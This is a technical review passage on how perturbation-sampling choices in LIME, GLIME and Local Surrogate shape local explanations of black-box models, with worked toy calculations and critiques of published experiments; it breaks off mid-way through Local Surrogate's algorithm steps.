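# Choosing perturbation samples for local explanations: proximity, decision boundaries and epistemic uncertainty

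## Local explanations, perturbation samples and the three demands on them

A local explanation describes why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. Suppose a bank's model estimates that an applicant has a 5% chance of defaulting on a loan. The applicant or the bank may want to know which entries on the form raised or lowered that estimate. Nobody can work this out by reading the millions of parameters in a neural network, and some models can be accessed only through an interface that returns predictions. Many explanation methods therefore treat the model as a black box, sending it inputs and recording its outputs without examining its internal workings.

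The usual approach is to alter the input many times, observe how the output changes, and summarise the changes with a simple model that a person can read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known form of this approach, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The list depends entirely on the altered copies of the input, so two analysts who alter the input differently can get different explanations of the same prediction.

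### From one prediction to a list of coefficients

The input to explain is the instance, written $x_0$, and each altered copy is a perturbation, written $z$. The first step is to define the features. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) describe them as columns in a table, words in a text, or patches of similar pixels in an image. A program then makes perturbations by changing some of the features, for example by redrawing a number, masking a word or greying out a patch. It runs the black box $f$ on each perturbation and records the output, usually the probability of one class.

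Next, every perturbation gets a weight $\pi(z)$ between 0 and 1 that falls with its distance from the instance. The function $\pi$ is the locality kernel, and its width $w$ sets how fast the weight falls. Finally the program fits a simple model, the surrogate, to the answers. The surrogate is usually linear and the fit is weighted least squares:

$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_{\beta_0,\,\beta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi(z_i)\,\bigl(f(z_i)-\beta_0-\beta^{\top}z_i\bigr)^2$$

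Each term is the squared gap between the black box's answer and the surrogate's, multiplied by the weight, so a miss close to the instance costs more than an equal miss far away. The fitted coefficients are the explanation. A large positive one means that raising the feature raises the predicted probability in the neighbourhood. (Ribeiro and colleagues also penalise complexity, which in practice caps the number of features with a nonzero coefficient.)

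When the samples determine every coefficient, the solution has a closed form, $\hat\beta=(Z^{\top}WZ)^{-1}Z^{\top}Wy$. The rows of $Z$ are the perturbations, each with a leading 1 for the intercept, $W$ is the diagonal matrix of weights, and $y$ is the column of black-box answers. Because $Z$ and $W$ depend only on where the samples lie, a program can plan the samples by calculating, before making any queries, how strongly an error in any one answer would change the coefficients.

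Planning is worthwhile because queries take time and sometimes cost money. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 perturbations, but around ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception image network. The number of queries allowed for one explanation is the query budget.

### A two-feature example

A toy classifier keeps the arithmetic easy. It has two standardised features, $u_1$ and $u_2$, both measured from the instance, which therefore sits at (0, 0). The probability of the positive class is

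$$f(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(u_1-1.5)}}$$

At the instance, $f$ is about 0.05, so the model confidently predicts the negative class. The decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, is the line $u_1=1.5$, on which $f$ is exactly 0.5. The slope in $u_1$ is $2f(1-f)$, or about 0.09 at the instance and 0.5 at the boundary. The feature $u_2$ has no effect anywhere, so a sound explanation should give it a coefficient of zero. The right coefficient for $u_1$ is less obvious because the slope varies.

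The example uses the locality kernel $\pi=\exp(-r^2/(2w^2))$, where $r$ is the distance from the instance and $w=0.75\sqrt2$, about 1.06. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) describes a width of $0.75\sqrt d$ for $d$ features as the standard LIME configuration. This kernel gives a weight of 0.64 to a sample one unit away, 0.37 to the nearest point of the boundary, and 0.02 to a sample three units away.

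Papers differ on these conventions enough to affect numerical comparisons. Ribeiro and colleagues write the kernel without the factor 2, which would lower the weight at the boundary from 0.37 to 0.14. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) includes the factor but prints the default width as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, or 1.22 for two features.

### Three demands on a sample

Samples should lie close to the instance because the explanation concerns one prediction. A black box may respond to income quite differently for this applicant than for someone much richer.

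The samples should also fall on both sides of the decision boundary. Some black boxes return only a class label, and in the toy example such a black box would give every sample with $u_1$ below 1.5 the same label. A surface fitted only to those samples would be flat, with both coefficients zero, as if neither feature mattered. Using probabilities reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since $f$ changes very little far below the boundary. Knab and colleagues classify perturbations that do not adequately represent the local decision boundary as a failure of locality.

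A sample should also be informative about what is still unknown. A query is mostly wasted at a point where the surrogate's prediction is already well supported. This demand comes from active learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm selects which examples to have labelled instead of accepting a random batch.

Chugh and colleagues compare several methods on all three demands in a figure, using a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, and present their own method as the one that meets all three together. But the demands are in tension, which is visible even with the toy classifier.

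Proximity conflicts with covering the boundary because the boundary may be far from the instance. Here it is 1.5 units away, so samples beyond it have a weight of at most 0.37, and samples gathered around it come from a region where $f$ is more than five times as steep as it is at the instance.

Proximity conflicts with information because distant points determine the slope of a line more precisely. If the answers scatter about the line by a fixed amount, the slope estimated from two equally weighted queries at $u_1=\pm a$ has a variance proportional to $1/a^2$, so doubling the distance cuts the variance to a quarter. Queries chosen to inform a flexible surrogate can also move away from the instance. *Select Wisely and Explain* (Saini and Prasad, 2021) used a wavy one-dimensional function to test a rule that always queries the point of greatest uncertainty. The queries spread over the whole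 interval and did not concentrate near the instance.

Covering the boundary conflicts with choosing informative samples once a few samples lie on both sides of it. Another query near (1.5, 0) would then add little new information. The effect of $u_2$ may still be uncertain, and a query at (0, 1) would reduce that uncertainty more, even though the class there is not in doubt.

The methods prioritize different demands. LIME and GLIME use only distance. Local Surrogate, US-LIME and ABLE target the decision boundary, while BayesLIME, UnRAvEL and EAGLE compute a measure of uncertainty and query the model where it is high.

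### What the samples estimate, and how precisely

A set of samples can be judged only against what it is meant to estimate. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, define a local explanation as the surrogate with the smallest expected loss over a stated distribution of perturbations around the instance. They show that eight popular methods, including LIME, fit this definition and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss function. The explanation target is the set of coefficients that the surrogate would reach with unlimited samples under one such neighbourhood and weighting.

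A local explanation of the toy classifier could target many different slopes. A line through the exact values of $f$ at $u_1=-0.1$ and $0.1$ has slope 0.09. The slope is 0.17 for the values at $-1.5$ and $1.5$, and 0.46 for those at 1 and 2, which lie on either side of the boundary. More sampling would not reconcile these slopes, because none of them involves randomness and each is correct for its own pair of points.

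Han and colleagues prove a general version, which they call a no free lunch theorem. For any surrogate that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst loss is at least as large as the worst loss, over all inputs, of the best surrogate in the class. So if a linear model cannot reproduce the black box everywhere, every linear explanation is inaccurate in some neighbourhood, and there is no best explanation unless a neighbourhood is specified. If the black box is itself linear, one linear surrogate can be right in every neighbourhood.

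Precision is a separate matter: how close a run with a limited number of samples comes to its own target. Garreau and von Luxburg analysed LIME's default treatment of tabular data, which first sorts each feature into bins. For a bounded black box and a fit without regularisation, they derive an explicit vector $\beta^f$ and show that the coefficients $\hat\beta_n$ from $n$ samples concentrate around it. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\eta$ they give a sample size beyond which

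$$P\bigl(\lVert\hat\beta_n-\beta^f\rVert\ge\varepsilon\bigr)\le\eta$$

The vector $\beta^f$ depends on the kernel width, the binning and the black box. Taking more samples brings repeated runs closer to $\beta^f$ but does not change it. Target and precision are not fully independent in practice, because the sample size needed to guarantee a given precision grows very fast as the kernel narrows.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, separated the two experimentally. They built data with eight features, used a decision tree to split the space into six regions, and made a different set of three features matter in each. They then trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point per region. The selected features varied between runs, so the explanations lacked precision. In several regions, LIME also favoured the features that define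 the split over those that matter locally. For one of the points, they cut the spread of the perturbations to a tenth, and LIME recovered the three locally relevant features. With more samples at the original spread, LIME would presumably have selected the wrong features more consistently.

A rule for selecting samples can affect both the target of a local explanation and the precision of its estimate. The effective neighbourhood is the sample density multiplied by the kernel, so changing where samples fall may improve precision but also move the target, which introduces bias.

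### Four quantities under one name

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more queries can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is variability that remains no matter how many queries one makes. Chugh and colleagues argue that queries aimed at aleatoric noise are therefore ineffective, and that a method should look for epistemic uncertainty about the surrogate.

The distinction needs care with black boxes because most are deterministic. The toy example has no noise, but it does have misfit, because a straight line cannot follow an S-shaped curve. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) represent the misfit as a random error with variance $\sigma^2/\pi(z)$, which allows larger errors further from the instance. They show that as the number of perturbations grows, uncertainty about the coefficients goes to zero while the error term converges to the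 bias of the linear model. For a linear surrogate, misfit thus takes the place of aleatoric uncertainty, although it is not random and a more flexible surrogate would reduce it.

Against that background, "uncertainty" in the literature on perturbations refers to at least four different quantities.

Class ambiguity is how close the black box's own class probabilities are to a tie. According to Chugh and colleagues, US-LIME selects samples on this basis. In the toy example, ambiguity peaks along $u_1=1.5$, and more queries would not change this, because ambiguity is a property of $f$ rather than of our knowledge of $f$.

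Uncertainty about the coefficients is epistemic. A Bayesian linear surrogate starts with a probability distribution over possible coefficients and updates it with each prediction from the model being explained. The spread of the updated distribution measures how uncertain the coefficients remain. Slack and colleagues give an example from COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending. After 100 perturbations, the plausible ranges of the leading coefficients overlapped, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. After 2,000, the ranges had narrowed and one feature was clearly the most important.

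The predictive variance of a linear surrogate measures how far the black box's output at a new point may fall from the surrogate's prediction. It combines the effect of coefficient uncertainty at that point with the surrogate's misfit to the black box. More queries reduce only the part due to coefficient uncertainty.

A Gaussian process is a different kind of surrogate that describes a family of smooth curves through the answers instead of a single plane. With a typical covariance function, which sets how similar the outputs at nearby inputs should be, its standard deviation is small near queried points and large far from all of them. This uncertainty is also epistemic, but it concerns the function's value at a point, whereas an explanation consists of coefficients.

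These quantities can lead to different choices of the next query. Suppose the only queries so far were at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the two candidates are (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5). Class ambiguity is higher at (1.5, 0), where $f$ is 0.5, than at (0, 1.5), where it is 0.05. But the queries so far vary only in $u_1$, so querying (0, 1.5) would do more to reduce a linear surrogate's uncertainty about its coefficients. The surrogate's predictive variance is also higher there. The same is true of a Gaussian process that treats all directions alike, since (0, 1.5) is 1.8 units from the nearest query and (1.5, 0) is only half a unit away.

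### Local fidelity and stability

Local fidelity, one of two properties that recur when researchers compare methods, is how well the surrogate reproduces the black box within a stated neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues treat it as essential because an explanation faithful to the model everywhere would usually have to be the model itself.

Any measure of how well a surrogate fits $f$ has to specify the neighbourhood. The straight line that touches $f$ at the instance has slope 0.09. At $u_1=0.2$ it misses the true value by less than 0.004, but at the boundary it gives 0.18 where $f$ is 0.50, and a tester who looked only there would call it a poor explanation. The choice of test points also matters because a surrogate can accidentally fit the samples used to produce it, particularly when they are few. Han and colleagues recommend holding some perturbations back for validation and testing,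 and note that, as far as they know, implementations of LIME do not do this.

Stability is how similar a method's explanations of the same instance are across repeated runs. Slack and colleagues call variation between runs "inconsistency" and reserve "instability" for large changes in the explanation after a tiny change in the input, while Knab and colleagues use "stability" for both. A method can give similar explanations across runs but very different ones for two nearly identical inputs, so the two properties need separate tests.

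To measure stability across reruns, researchers often compare the five features with the largest coefficients in each run. If $S_i$ and $S_j$ are the top-5 sets from two runs, their Jaccard similarity is

$$J(S_i,S_j)=\frac{|S_i\cap S_j|}{|S_i\cup S_j|}$$

Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. Two sets that share four features have six distinct features between them and score 4/6, or 0.67, so a single substitution already costs a third of the scale. Chugh and colleagues report this similarity, for which higher is better. Saini and Prasad report the Jaccard distance, $1-J$, for which lower is better. (The sentence beside their formula gives 0 as the distance between sets with no common feature; by the formula it is 1.)

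The measure does not depend on the order, sign or size of the coefficients, and the score expected by chance varies with the number of features. Two random choices of five features have an expected similarity of 0.35 when there are ten to choose from and 0.10 when there are thirty, so a score of 0.5 is much less impressive on a dataset with few columns. A high score does not imply fidelity either, since a program that named the same five features for every input would score 1 without querying the black box. The measure is no use for the toy classifier, whose two features are always in the top five, so the spread of the coefficients across reruns has to be used instead.

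## LIME and GLIME: choosing samples by distance alone

LIME samples perturbations widely, then weights each one in the fit by its distance from the instance being explained. GLIME, a later generalisation of LIME, instead uses distance to decide where to sample. Both methods can draw every sample before querying the black box.

### How LIME perturbs a row of a table

The documentation for LIME's Python library lists the default settings for tabular data, and *lime tabular*, a copy of the source code on Hugging Face, contains the individual steps.

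The program first splits each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, so that an income of 38,000 might become "between 30,000 and 45,000". For each of 5,000 perturbations, it then picks a random bin for every feature, in proportion to the number of training rows in that bin, and draws a value inside the bin. The black box receives these values, while the surrogate receives only a row of zeros and ones, written $z'$, with a 1 for each feature whose bin matches the instance's bin.

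The program also uses the zeros and ones to measure distance. A perturbation with $k$ features in other bins lies $\sqrt k$ from the instance and gets the weight $\exp(-k/(2w^2))$, where the width $w$ is $0.75\sqrt d$ by default for $d$ features. Finally, the program runs the weighted least-squares fit with $z'$ as the input, adding a penalty $\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ on large coefficients to the sum. This is ridge regression, and LIME sets $\lambda=1$.

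The procedure uses only the instance's bins, not its exact values. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that two instances in the same bins therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. The procedure also treats a perturbation just across a bin edge as no closer than one at the far end of the data.

A user can switch the binning off. LIME then draws each feature from a normal distribution with the training data's standard deviation, and by default it centres that distribution on the feature's mean. An option called `sample_around_instance` moves the centre to the instance, although in the code it has no effect while binning is on. (Zhang and colleagues describe LIME's default as sampling near the test point, which fits the option better than the documented default.)

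Changing the centre of sampling more than doubles LIME's coefficient of $u_1$ for the toy classifier. Suppose LIME samples $u$ from $N(0,I)$ around the instance and applies the default kernel. The effective neighbourhood, which is the sampling density times the kernel, is then also normal, centred at the instance with variance 0.53 in each direction. With unlimited samples and no penalty, the coefficient is 0.14. If the instance lies two standard deviations below the data mean in $u_1$ and LIME samples around the mean instead, the centre of the effective neighbourhood moves to $u_1=1.06$, most of the way to the boundary, and the coefficient rises to 0.33. The toy figures in this section are the author's own calculations.

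### How many samples effectively count

A set of samples with unequal weights carries less information than an equally large set with equal weights. The effective sample size, $(\sum\pi_i)^2/\sum\pi_i^2$, is a common measure of this loss. It equals $n$ when all weights are the same and falls towards 1 when one sample has nearly all the weight. It is exact for the precision of a weighted average but only a rough guide for regression coefficients.

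When $u$ comes from $N(0,I)$ around the instance, the average weight is $(1+1/w^2)^{-d/2}$ and the average squared weight is $(1+2/w^2)^{-d/2}$. In a large sample, the share that effectively counts is therefore

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}=\left(\frac{1+2/w^2}{(1+1/w^2)^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

The table shows the formula's results for LIME's default budget of 5,000 samples. These figures are also the author's own calculations, not results from a published study.

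| Features | Kernel width | Share that counts | Out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.06 (default) | 78% | about 3,900 |
| 10 | 2.37 (default) | 89% | about 4,460 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 36% | 1,800 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.6% | about 30 |

At the default width nearly every sample counts, which helps precision, but the kernel hardly distinguishes near samples from far ones. A sample's typical distance from the instance and the default width both grow like $\sqrt d$. As features are added, almost all samples end up at about the same distance with about the same weight, roughly 0.41. Even with two features, removing the kernel only changes the toy coefficient from 0.14 to 0.16.

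Binning weakens the kernel further. A perturbation that differs from the instance in every bin has $k=d$ and a weight of $\exp(-1/1.125)$, again 0.41. This is the lowest weight any sample can have, regardless of the number of features.

A narrow kernel keeps the fit local but leaves few effective samples to estimate it. At $w=0.5$ with ten features, the fit estimates ten coefficients and an intercept from about 30 effective samples.

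### What the width does to the explanation

Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what the version with bins converges to as the kernel becomes very wide. With $p$ bins per feature, the coefficient of feature $j$ tends to

$$\beta_j\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(\mathbb E\bigl[f(x)\mid x_j\text{ in the instance's bin}\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[f(x)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

The first average covers samples that share the instance's bin for feature $j$, and the second covers all samples. The other features range over the whole dataset in both, so the coefficient for feature $j$ is local only in that feature. The authors consider this limit a good approximation wherever the default width is large.

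The result is even simpler for a linear black box. If $f$ has slope $\lambda_j$ in feature $j$, the coefficient is $\lambda_j$ times the difference between the mean of the instance's bin and the average of the other bins' means. The kernel width does not appear in this formula.

The gap can be zero. If a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10 and cut into five bins, the bin means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. For an instance in the middle bin, the other means average to 0, which is also the middle bin's mean, so the coefficient is zero however steep the black box is. With four bins and an instance between 0 and 5, the coefficient is $3.3\lambda_j$. Garreau and von Luxburg tested both settings on the same linear model with ten features, and going from four bins to five brought all the coefficients close to zero.

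When features interact, the width does matter, and it can reverse an explanation. In one experiment, a kernel regressor was trained on a dataset of wines and LIME was run 100 times at each of many widths. One of the plotted coefficients changes sign as the width grows, so a user could conclude that the same feature raises or lowers the prediction, depending on the width.

They also state that every coefficient goes to zero as the width does, and their plots show this happening. This is hard to reconcile with the linear result, which does not depend on the width. With one feature and two bins, for example, an unpenalised line passes through both bin averages regardless of the weights, so its slope cannot shrink. The shrinkage more likely comes from the ridge penalty, which their formulas omit but their experiments keep at 1. The penalty dominates when all the other terms in the sum become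 tiny.

They recommend a large width and find the default satisfactory. A large width avoids vanishing coefficients and most of the sign changes, but it localises the explanation only weakly, as calculated above.

The theorem's guaranteed sample size is too large to help in choosing how many samples to draw. For ten features, four bins, the default width and a black box bounded by 1, the theorem requires about $3\times10^{20}$ samples to be within 0.1 of the target with 95% probability. Narrowing the kernel to 0.5 multiplies that by roughly $10^{20}$. In the paper's experiments, 5,000 samples were enough for a close match with the theory, so the guarantee is extremely pessimistic, although it correctly implies that a narrower kernel needs more samples.

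### Three sources of uncertainty in repeated runs

Zhang and colleagues considered LIME from the perspective of a user who runs it more than once. They distinguish three kinds of variation: randomness from sampling, sensitivity to settings such as sample size and spread, and differences between data points in how credible the explanations make the black box look.

Their synthetic data with six regions, described earlier, illustrate the first two. The team also repeated that experiment with a gradient-boosted tree model in place of the random forest. Cutting the spread of the perturbations again brought out the locally relevant features, but one of the features that split the space stayed in the selection. (As printed, the rule that labels the data would give every point the same label, since it asks whether a sum of non-negative inputs is at least zero. The actual inputs were presumably centred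 differently.)

For the third source, they used the 20 Newsgroups dataset of about 20,000 posts and trained naive Bayes classifiers on two pairs of topics, with test accuracies of 0.907 and 0.921. They then ran LIME 100 times on each of two posts from the "electronics versus cryptography" pair. For one post, LIME repeatedly selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", which fit the topic. For the other, it selected words with no clear connection to either topic, although the classifier was the same.

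LIME's explanations were more consistent on the COMPAS recidivism data. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest on twelve columns to imitate the risk score, ran LIME 50 times on each of two people with a high score, and recorded the top five features. The same five came up consistently for both people: juvenile felonies, prior offences, days in jail, race and age. They call the explanations trustworthy because of this agreement, but the evidence doesn't establish that. They tested only two people, and a wide kernel would also be expected to produce agreement between runs, since it estimates the same global averages every time.

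### Moving the kernel into the sampling distribution

If distant samples will get little weight, a program might as well not draw them. *LIME and Neighborhood*, an SLDS LMU chapter about the effect of LIME's weights, mentions this alternative, which merges the sampling and weighting steps. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) turned it into a general framework and tested it mainly on images.

For an image cut into $d$ patches, a row $z'$ of zeros and ones records which patches a perturbation keeps, and a reference, by default the patch's average colour, replaces the hidden ones. In the analysis by Tan and colleagues, LIME keeps or hides each patch with equal probability. Call this sampling distribution $P$. LIME then minimises

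$$\mathbb E_{z'\sim P}\bigl[\pi(z')\,\ell(z')\bigr]+\lambda\lVert v\rVert^2,\qquad \ell(z')=\bigl(f(z)-v^{\top}z'\bigr)^2$$

where $v$ holds the coefficients. The expectation is a sum over all $z'$ of $P(z')\,\pi(z')\,\ell(z')$, and nothing in that product reveals which factor was the sampling probability and which the weight. So one can multiply the two and rescale the result into a new distribution:

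$$\tilde P(z')=\frac{\pi(z')\,P(z')}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb E_{z'\sim P}\bigl[\pi(z')\bigr]$$

Dividing the whole objective by the constant $Z$ does not move its minimum, which leaves

$$\mathbb E_{z'\sim\tilde P}\bigl[\ell(z')\bigr]+\frac{\lambda}{Z}\lVert v\rVert^2$$

The samples now come from $\tilde P$ and all have weight 1. For LIME's kernel on image patches, sampling from $\tilde P$ means keeping each patch independently with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$. Here $\sigma$ is the kernel width in the notation of Tan and colleagues, whose kernel omits the factor 2. They call this version GLIME-Binomial.

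The same step works for the toy classifier. Instead of drawing samples from $N(0,I)$ and weighting them, a program can draw them directly from a normal distribution with variance $w^2/(1+w^2)$, which is 0.53 at the default width. The explanation target stays at 0.14, and the effective number of samples rises from 3,900 to 5,000. With ten features and $w=0.5$, the same change raises the effective number from 30 to 5,000.

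With other choices, the framework reproduces older methods. With no penalty and a special set of weights, it gives KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing credit among features. With Gaussian noise on the raw features, no weights and no penalty, it gives SmoothGrad, which averages the black box's gradient over noisy copies of the input.

### Why small weights leave the penalty in charge

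The factor $\lambda/Z$ explains much of LIME's instability when the kernel is narrow. The usual implementation uses a constant penalty $\alpha=1$ for the whole sum, which is $\lambda=1/n$ per sample. In the equal-weight form, the penalty becomes $1/(nZ)$, which stays strong until $n$ is much larger than $1/Z$.

Tan and colleagues give the example of an image with 20 patches, a width of 0.25 and 1,000 samples. A sample with one patch hidden has a weight of $e^{-16}$, about $10^{-7}$, and a sample with half of them hidden has a weight near $10^{-70}$. The chance that a random sample has at most one patch hidden is about 2 in 100,000, so a run of 1,000 will usually contain none. The average weight $Z$ is then about $10^{-6}$, which makes the penalty $1/(nZ)$ roughly 1,000, compared with a squared error of about 0.1 per sample. This penalty pushes all the coefficients close to zero, and their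 ranking depends on the tiny values that remain, which change from run to run.

These figures hold for particular settings. Tan and colleagues measured the Euclidean (L2) distance between the rows of zeros and ones, and Ribeiro and colleagues give L2 as an example for images. But according to LIME's documentation, the library's default for images is cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two rows. With cosine distance, a sample with half its patches hidden is only 0.29 away from the original. At a width of 0.25, the kernel in the tabular code would give that sample a weight of about 0.5, so someone using the library's defaults should not see weights of $10^{-70}$.

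The sampling scheme also affects how many samples are close to the original image. Ribeiro and colleagues describe first drawing the number of patches to keep, uniformly at random. With 20 patches, about one sample in ten would then have at most one hidden patch, compared with one in 50,000 when each patch is hidden independently with probability 1/2.

### The sample-complexity results

Tan and colleagues prove a bound for each method on the number of samples that brings the coefficients within $\varepsilon$ of their limit with probability at least $1-\delta$. For LIME the order of magnitude is

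$$\varepsilon^{-2}\,d^{9}\,2^{8d}\,e^{8/\sigma^2}\log(4d/\delta)$$

and for GLIME-Binomial it is

$$\varepsilon^{-2}\,d^{5}\,e^{4/\sigma^2}\log(4d/\delta)$$

The proof in the appendix gives a smaller bound for LIME, with $d^5\,2^{4d}\,e^{4/\sigma^2}$ in place of the first three factors after $\varepsilon^{-2}$. With this bound, the two methods' bounds differ by a factor of exactly $2^{4d}$, which is about $10^{24}$ for 20 patches. The gap is exponential in the number of patches with either LIME bound.

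Tan and colleagues conclude that LIME needs exponentially more samples. Their theorems only give sample sizes that are sufficient, so a larger number for LIME doesn't prove that it needs more. The scarcity of samples with one or two hidden patches is a more direct reason to expect slow convergence. The bound for GLIME-Binomial also still contains $e^{4/\sigma^2}$, which is $e^{64}$, or about $6\times10^{27}$, at a width of 0.25.

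### Gaussian, Laplace and uniform samples

GLIME-Binomial keeps LIME's target, but the other variants replace it. GLIME-Gauss adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the features, GLIME-Laplace uses the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution, and GLIME-Uniform draws the noise evenly from a box. All three leave out the kernel because the noise distribution already controls how far samples fall from the input.

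GLIME can also sample without a reference image. LIME's samples are the corners of a box between the image and its reference. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their average distance from the image was about 0.7 times the length of the image vector. The choice of reference affects LIME's explanation. With six references, including black, white and the average colour, agreement on the most important patch stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 samples.

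Without a penalty, the coefficients of GLIME-Gauss converge to the average gradient of the black box under the noise it adds, so they describe how the prediction responds to small changes. LIME's coefficients for images instead describe how the prediction changes when part of the picture disappears. The choice of $\sigma$ determines which average gradient GLIME-Gauss estimates. In the toy example, its coefficient of $u_1$ is 0.12 for $\sigma=0.5$ and 0.16 for $\sigma=1$, and it approaches 0.09, the slope at the instance, as $\sigma$ goes to zero.

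### The GLIME experiments

Tan and colleagues chose 100 ImageNet classes at random and took one image from each. They explained the predictions of two image classifiers, ResNet18 and a small Swin-Transformer, and kept each image's division into patches fixed so that only the sampling varied. For each image, they ran every method with ten random seeds and used Jaccard similarity to compare the 20 patches with the largest coefficients from each run.

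With a width of 0.25, LIME scored about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME-Binomial and GLIME-Gauss gave stable explanations with 200 to 400. Two control runs support attributing LIME's instability to its weights and penalty. Giving every sample a weight of 1 made LIME clearly more stable at small widths. Removing the penalty helped only a little, since the tiny weights still left the regression poorly determined. At widths of 1 and 5, neither change had much effect.

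GLIME-Binomial's scores at the smallest width, 0.25, are suspect. They were 0.95 with 128 samples and 0.998 with 1,024, but only 0.53 and 0.73 at a width of 1. The published formula gives a probability of about $10^{-7}$ of hiding a given patch at width 0.25. A run of 1,000 samples with 20 patches would then contain 0.002 hidden patches on average, so practically every query would be the unaltered image. With the factor 2 in the kernel, the whole run would contain about seven hidden patches, and most patches would still never be hidden. Such samples cannot show which patch matters. Either the implementation departs from the formula, or the near-perfect score reflects agreement among coefficients that the data do not distinguish. The factor of $6\times10^{27}$ in the convergence bound is another reason to doubt the scores.

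GLIME-Gauss scored between 0.87 and 0.92 at every width and sample size in the comparison. ALIME, an earlier variant that measures distance with a trained neural network, scored between 0.49 and 0.80.

The team measured fidelity with $R^2$, the share of variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. With 2,048 samples per image, LIME's $R^2$ was near zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, and lower than the GLIME variants' at every width tested. However, the scores do not share a test set, because LIME's is calculated from its own samples and weights, and each GLIME variant samples a different neighbourhood.

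A second measure compares surrogates over the same neighbourhoods of radius $\epsilon$, scoring each by $1/(1+\text{mean squared error})$. GLIME's fidelity peaked at radii somewhat larger than the $\sigma$ of the samples. The Laplace version did best in most neighbourhoods, though the Gaussian sometimes overtook it at large radii. Poor surrogates can score highly on this measure when $f$ is a probability. Close to the toy instance, where $f$ is about 0.05, a surrogate that always predicted zero would score 0.998.

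GLIME-Binomial was more stable than LIME on 100 film reviews from the IMDb dataset. In two small tests, each with ten participants, people rated explanations from 1 to 5. For correct predictions, they rated how well the explanation fitted their intuition, and GLIME averaged 3.37 against 2.96 for LIME. For wrong predictions, they rated how far the explanation helped them understand the error, and GLIME averaged 3.42 against 2.33 for LIME. The second gap is large and GLIME led on all ten images, but an explanation that people find helpful may still misdescribe the black box.

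### The boundary and the answers so far

Sampling closer to the instance makes it easier to miss the decision boundary. In the toy example, 6.7% of LIME's samples from $N(0,I)$ fall beyond $u_1=1.5$. Folding the default kernel into the sampling distribution lowers the share to 2.0%, and GLIME-Gauss with $\sigma=0.5$ lowers it to 0.13%. With 100 queries, GLIME-Gauss at this setting has an 87% chance of producing no sample on the positive side. If the model returns only class labels, the surrogate would then be flat. Neither method checks for this. Widening $\sigma$ until some samples cross the boundary would also spread samples in every direction that leads away from it.

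The methods also do not adapt their sampling to the model's outputs. LIME draws its 5,000th sample from the same distribution as its first, even if one coefficient settled after a few hundred queries and another is still changing sign. Tan and colleagues mention an earlier variant that uses hypothesis tests to decide how many samples a stable explanation needs, but it takes substantial computing time and does not address where to query next.

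## Local Surrogate: sampling around the nearest point of the decision boundary

Local Surrogate searches outwards from the instance until the predicted class changes, which marks the decision boundary. It then draws the samples for the fit around that point. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) proposed the method in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* because they found LIME's explanations too global. They argue that features that matter across the whole dataset can hide a feature that matters only near the instance, and that narrowing the kernel is not enough to reveal it.

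### Similar lines at three different instances

Their demonstration uses half-moons, a dataset of two interlocking crescents. They generated 1,000 points, trained a random forest on some of them and tested it on the rest. Its AUC was 0.93, meaning that it scored a random positive case above a random negative one 93% of the time. They then ran LIME on three instances in different parts of the plane and drew each surrogate's decision boundary, the line where its output equals 0.5.

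The three lines had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary runs in a different direction near each instance. At one instance, the nearest stretch of boundary suggested a negative slope, but LIME's line had a positive one. *FAT Forensics* (2019), which describes a Python toolbox, gives a similar example on the same kind of data, in which a LIME-like surrogate produced a tilted line although the local boundary was almost vertical.

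The demonstration doesn't isolate the choice of centre, though. According to the paper, LIME drew its samples around the mean of the data, so LIME's lines may be too global simply because the samples were spread too widely. (The paper reports using LIME's default parameters, but binning must have been off, since a surrogate fitted to bins has no straight boundary to draw.) A cleaner test would compare two equally small neighbourhoods, one around the instance and one around the nearest point of the boundary.

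Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) made half of that comparison in *Understanding surrogate explanations*. Three of them also developed Local Surrogate, but here the team explained a neural network trained on half-moons by drawing 2,000 samples uniformly from a ball centred on the instance, and varied the ball's radius. With the largest ball, the surrogate's coefficient for the first feature was positive. As the ball shrank, the coefficient became negative and the surrogate matched the network's classes better, until both the coefficient and the match levelled off. So samples centred on the instance can also recover the local boundary, provided the ball is large enough to reach it and small enough to exclude the rest of the boundary.

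### From the search to the fit

The search comes from Growing Spheres, an algorithm that Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, designed to find the smallest change that alters a prediction. Local Surrogate uses its first stage and then adds the fit:

1. Draw $n$ points uniformly in a ball of radius $\eta$ around the instance and query the black box on all of them.
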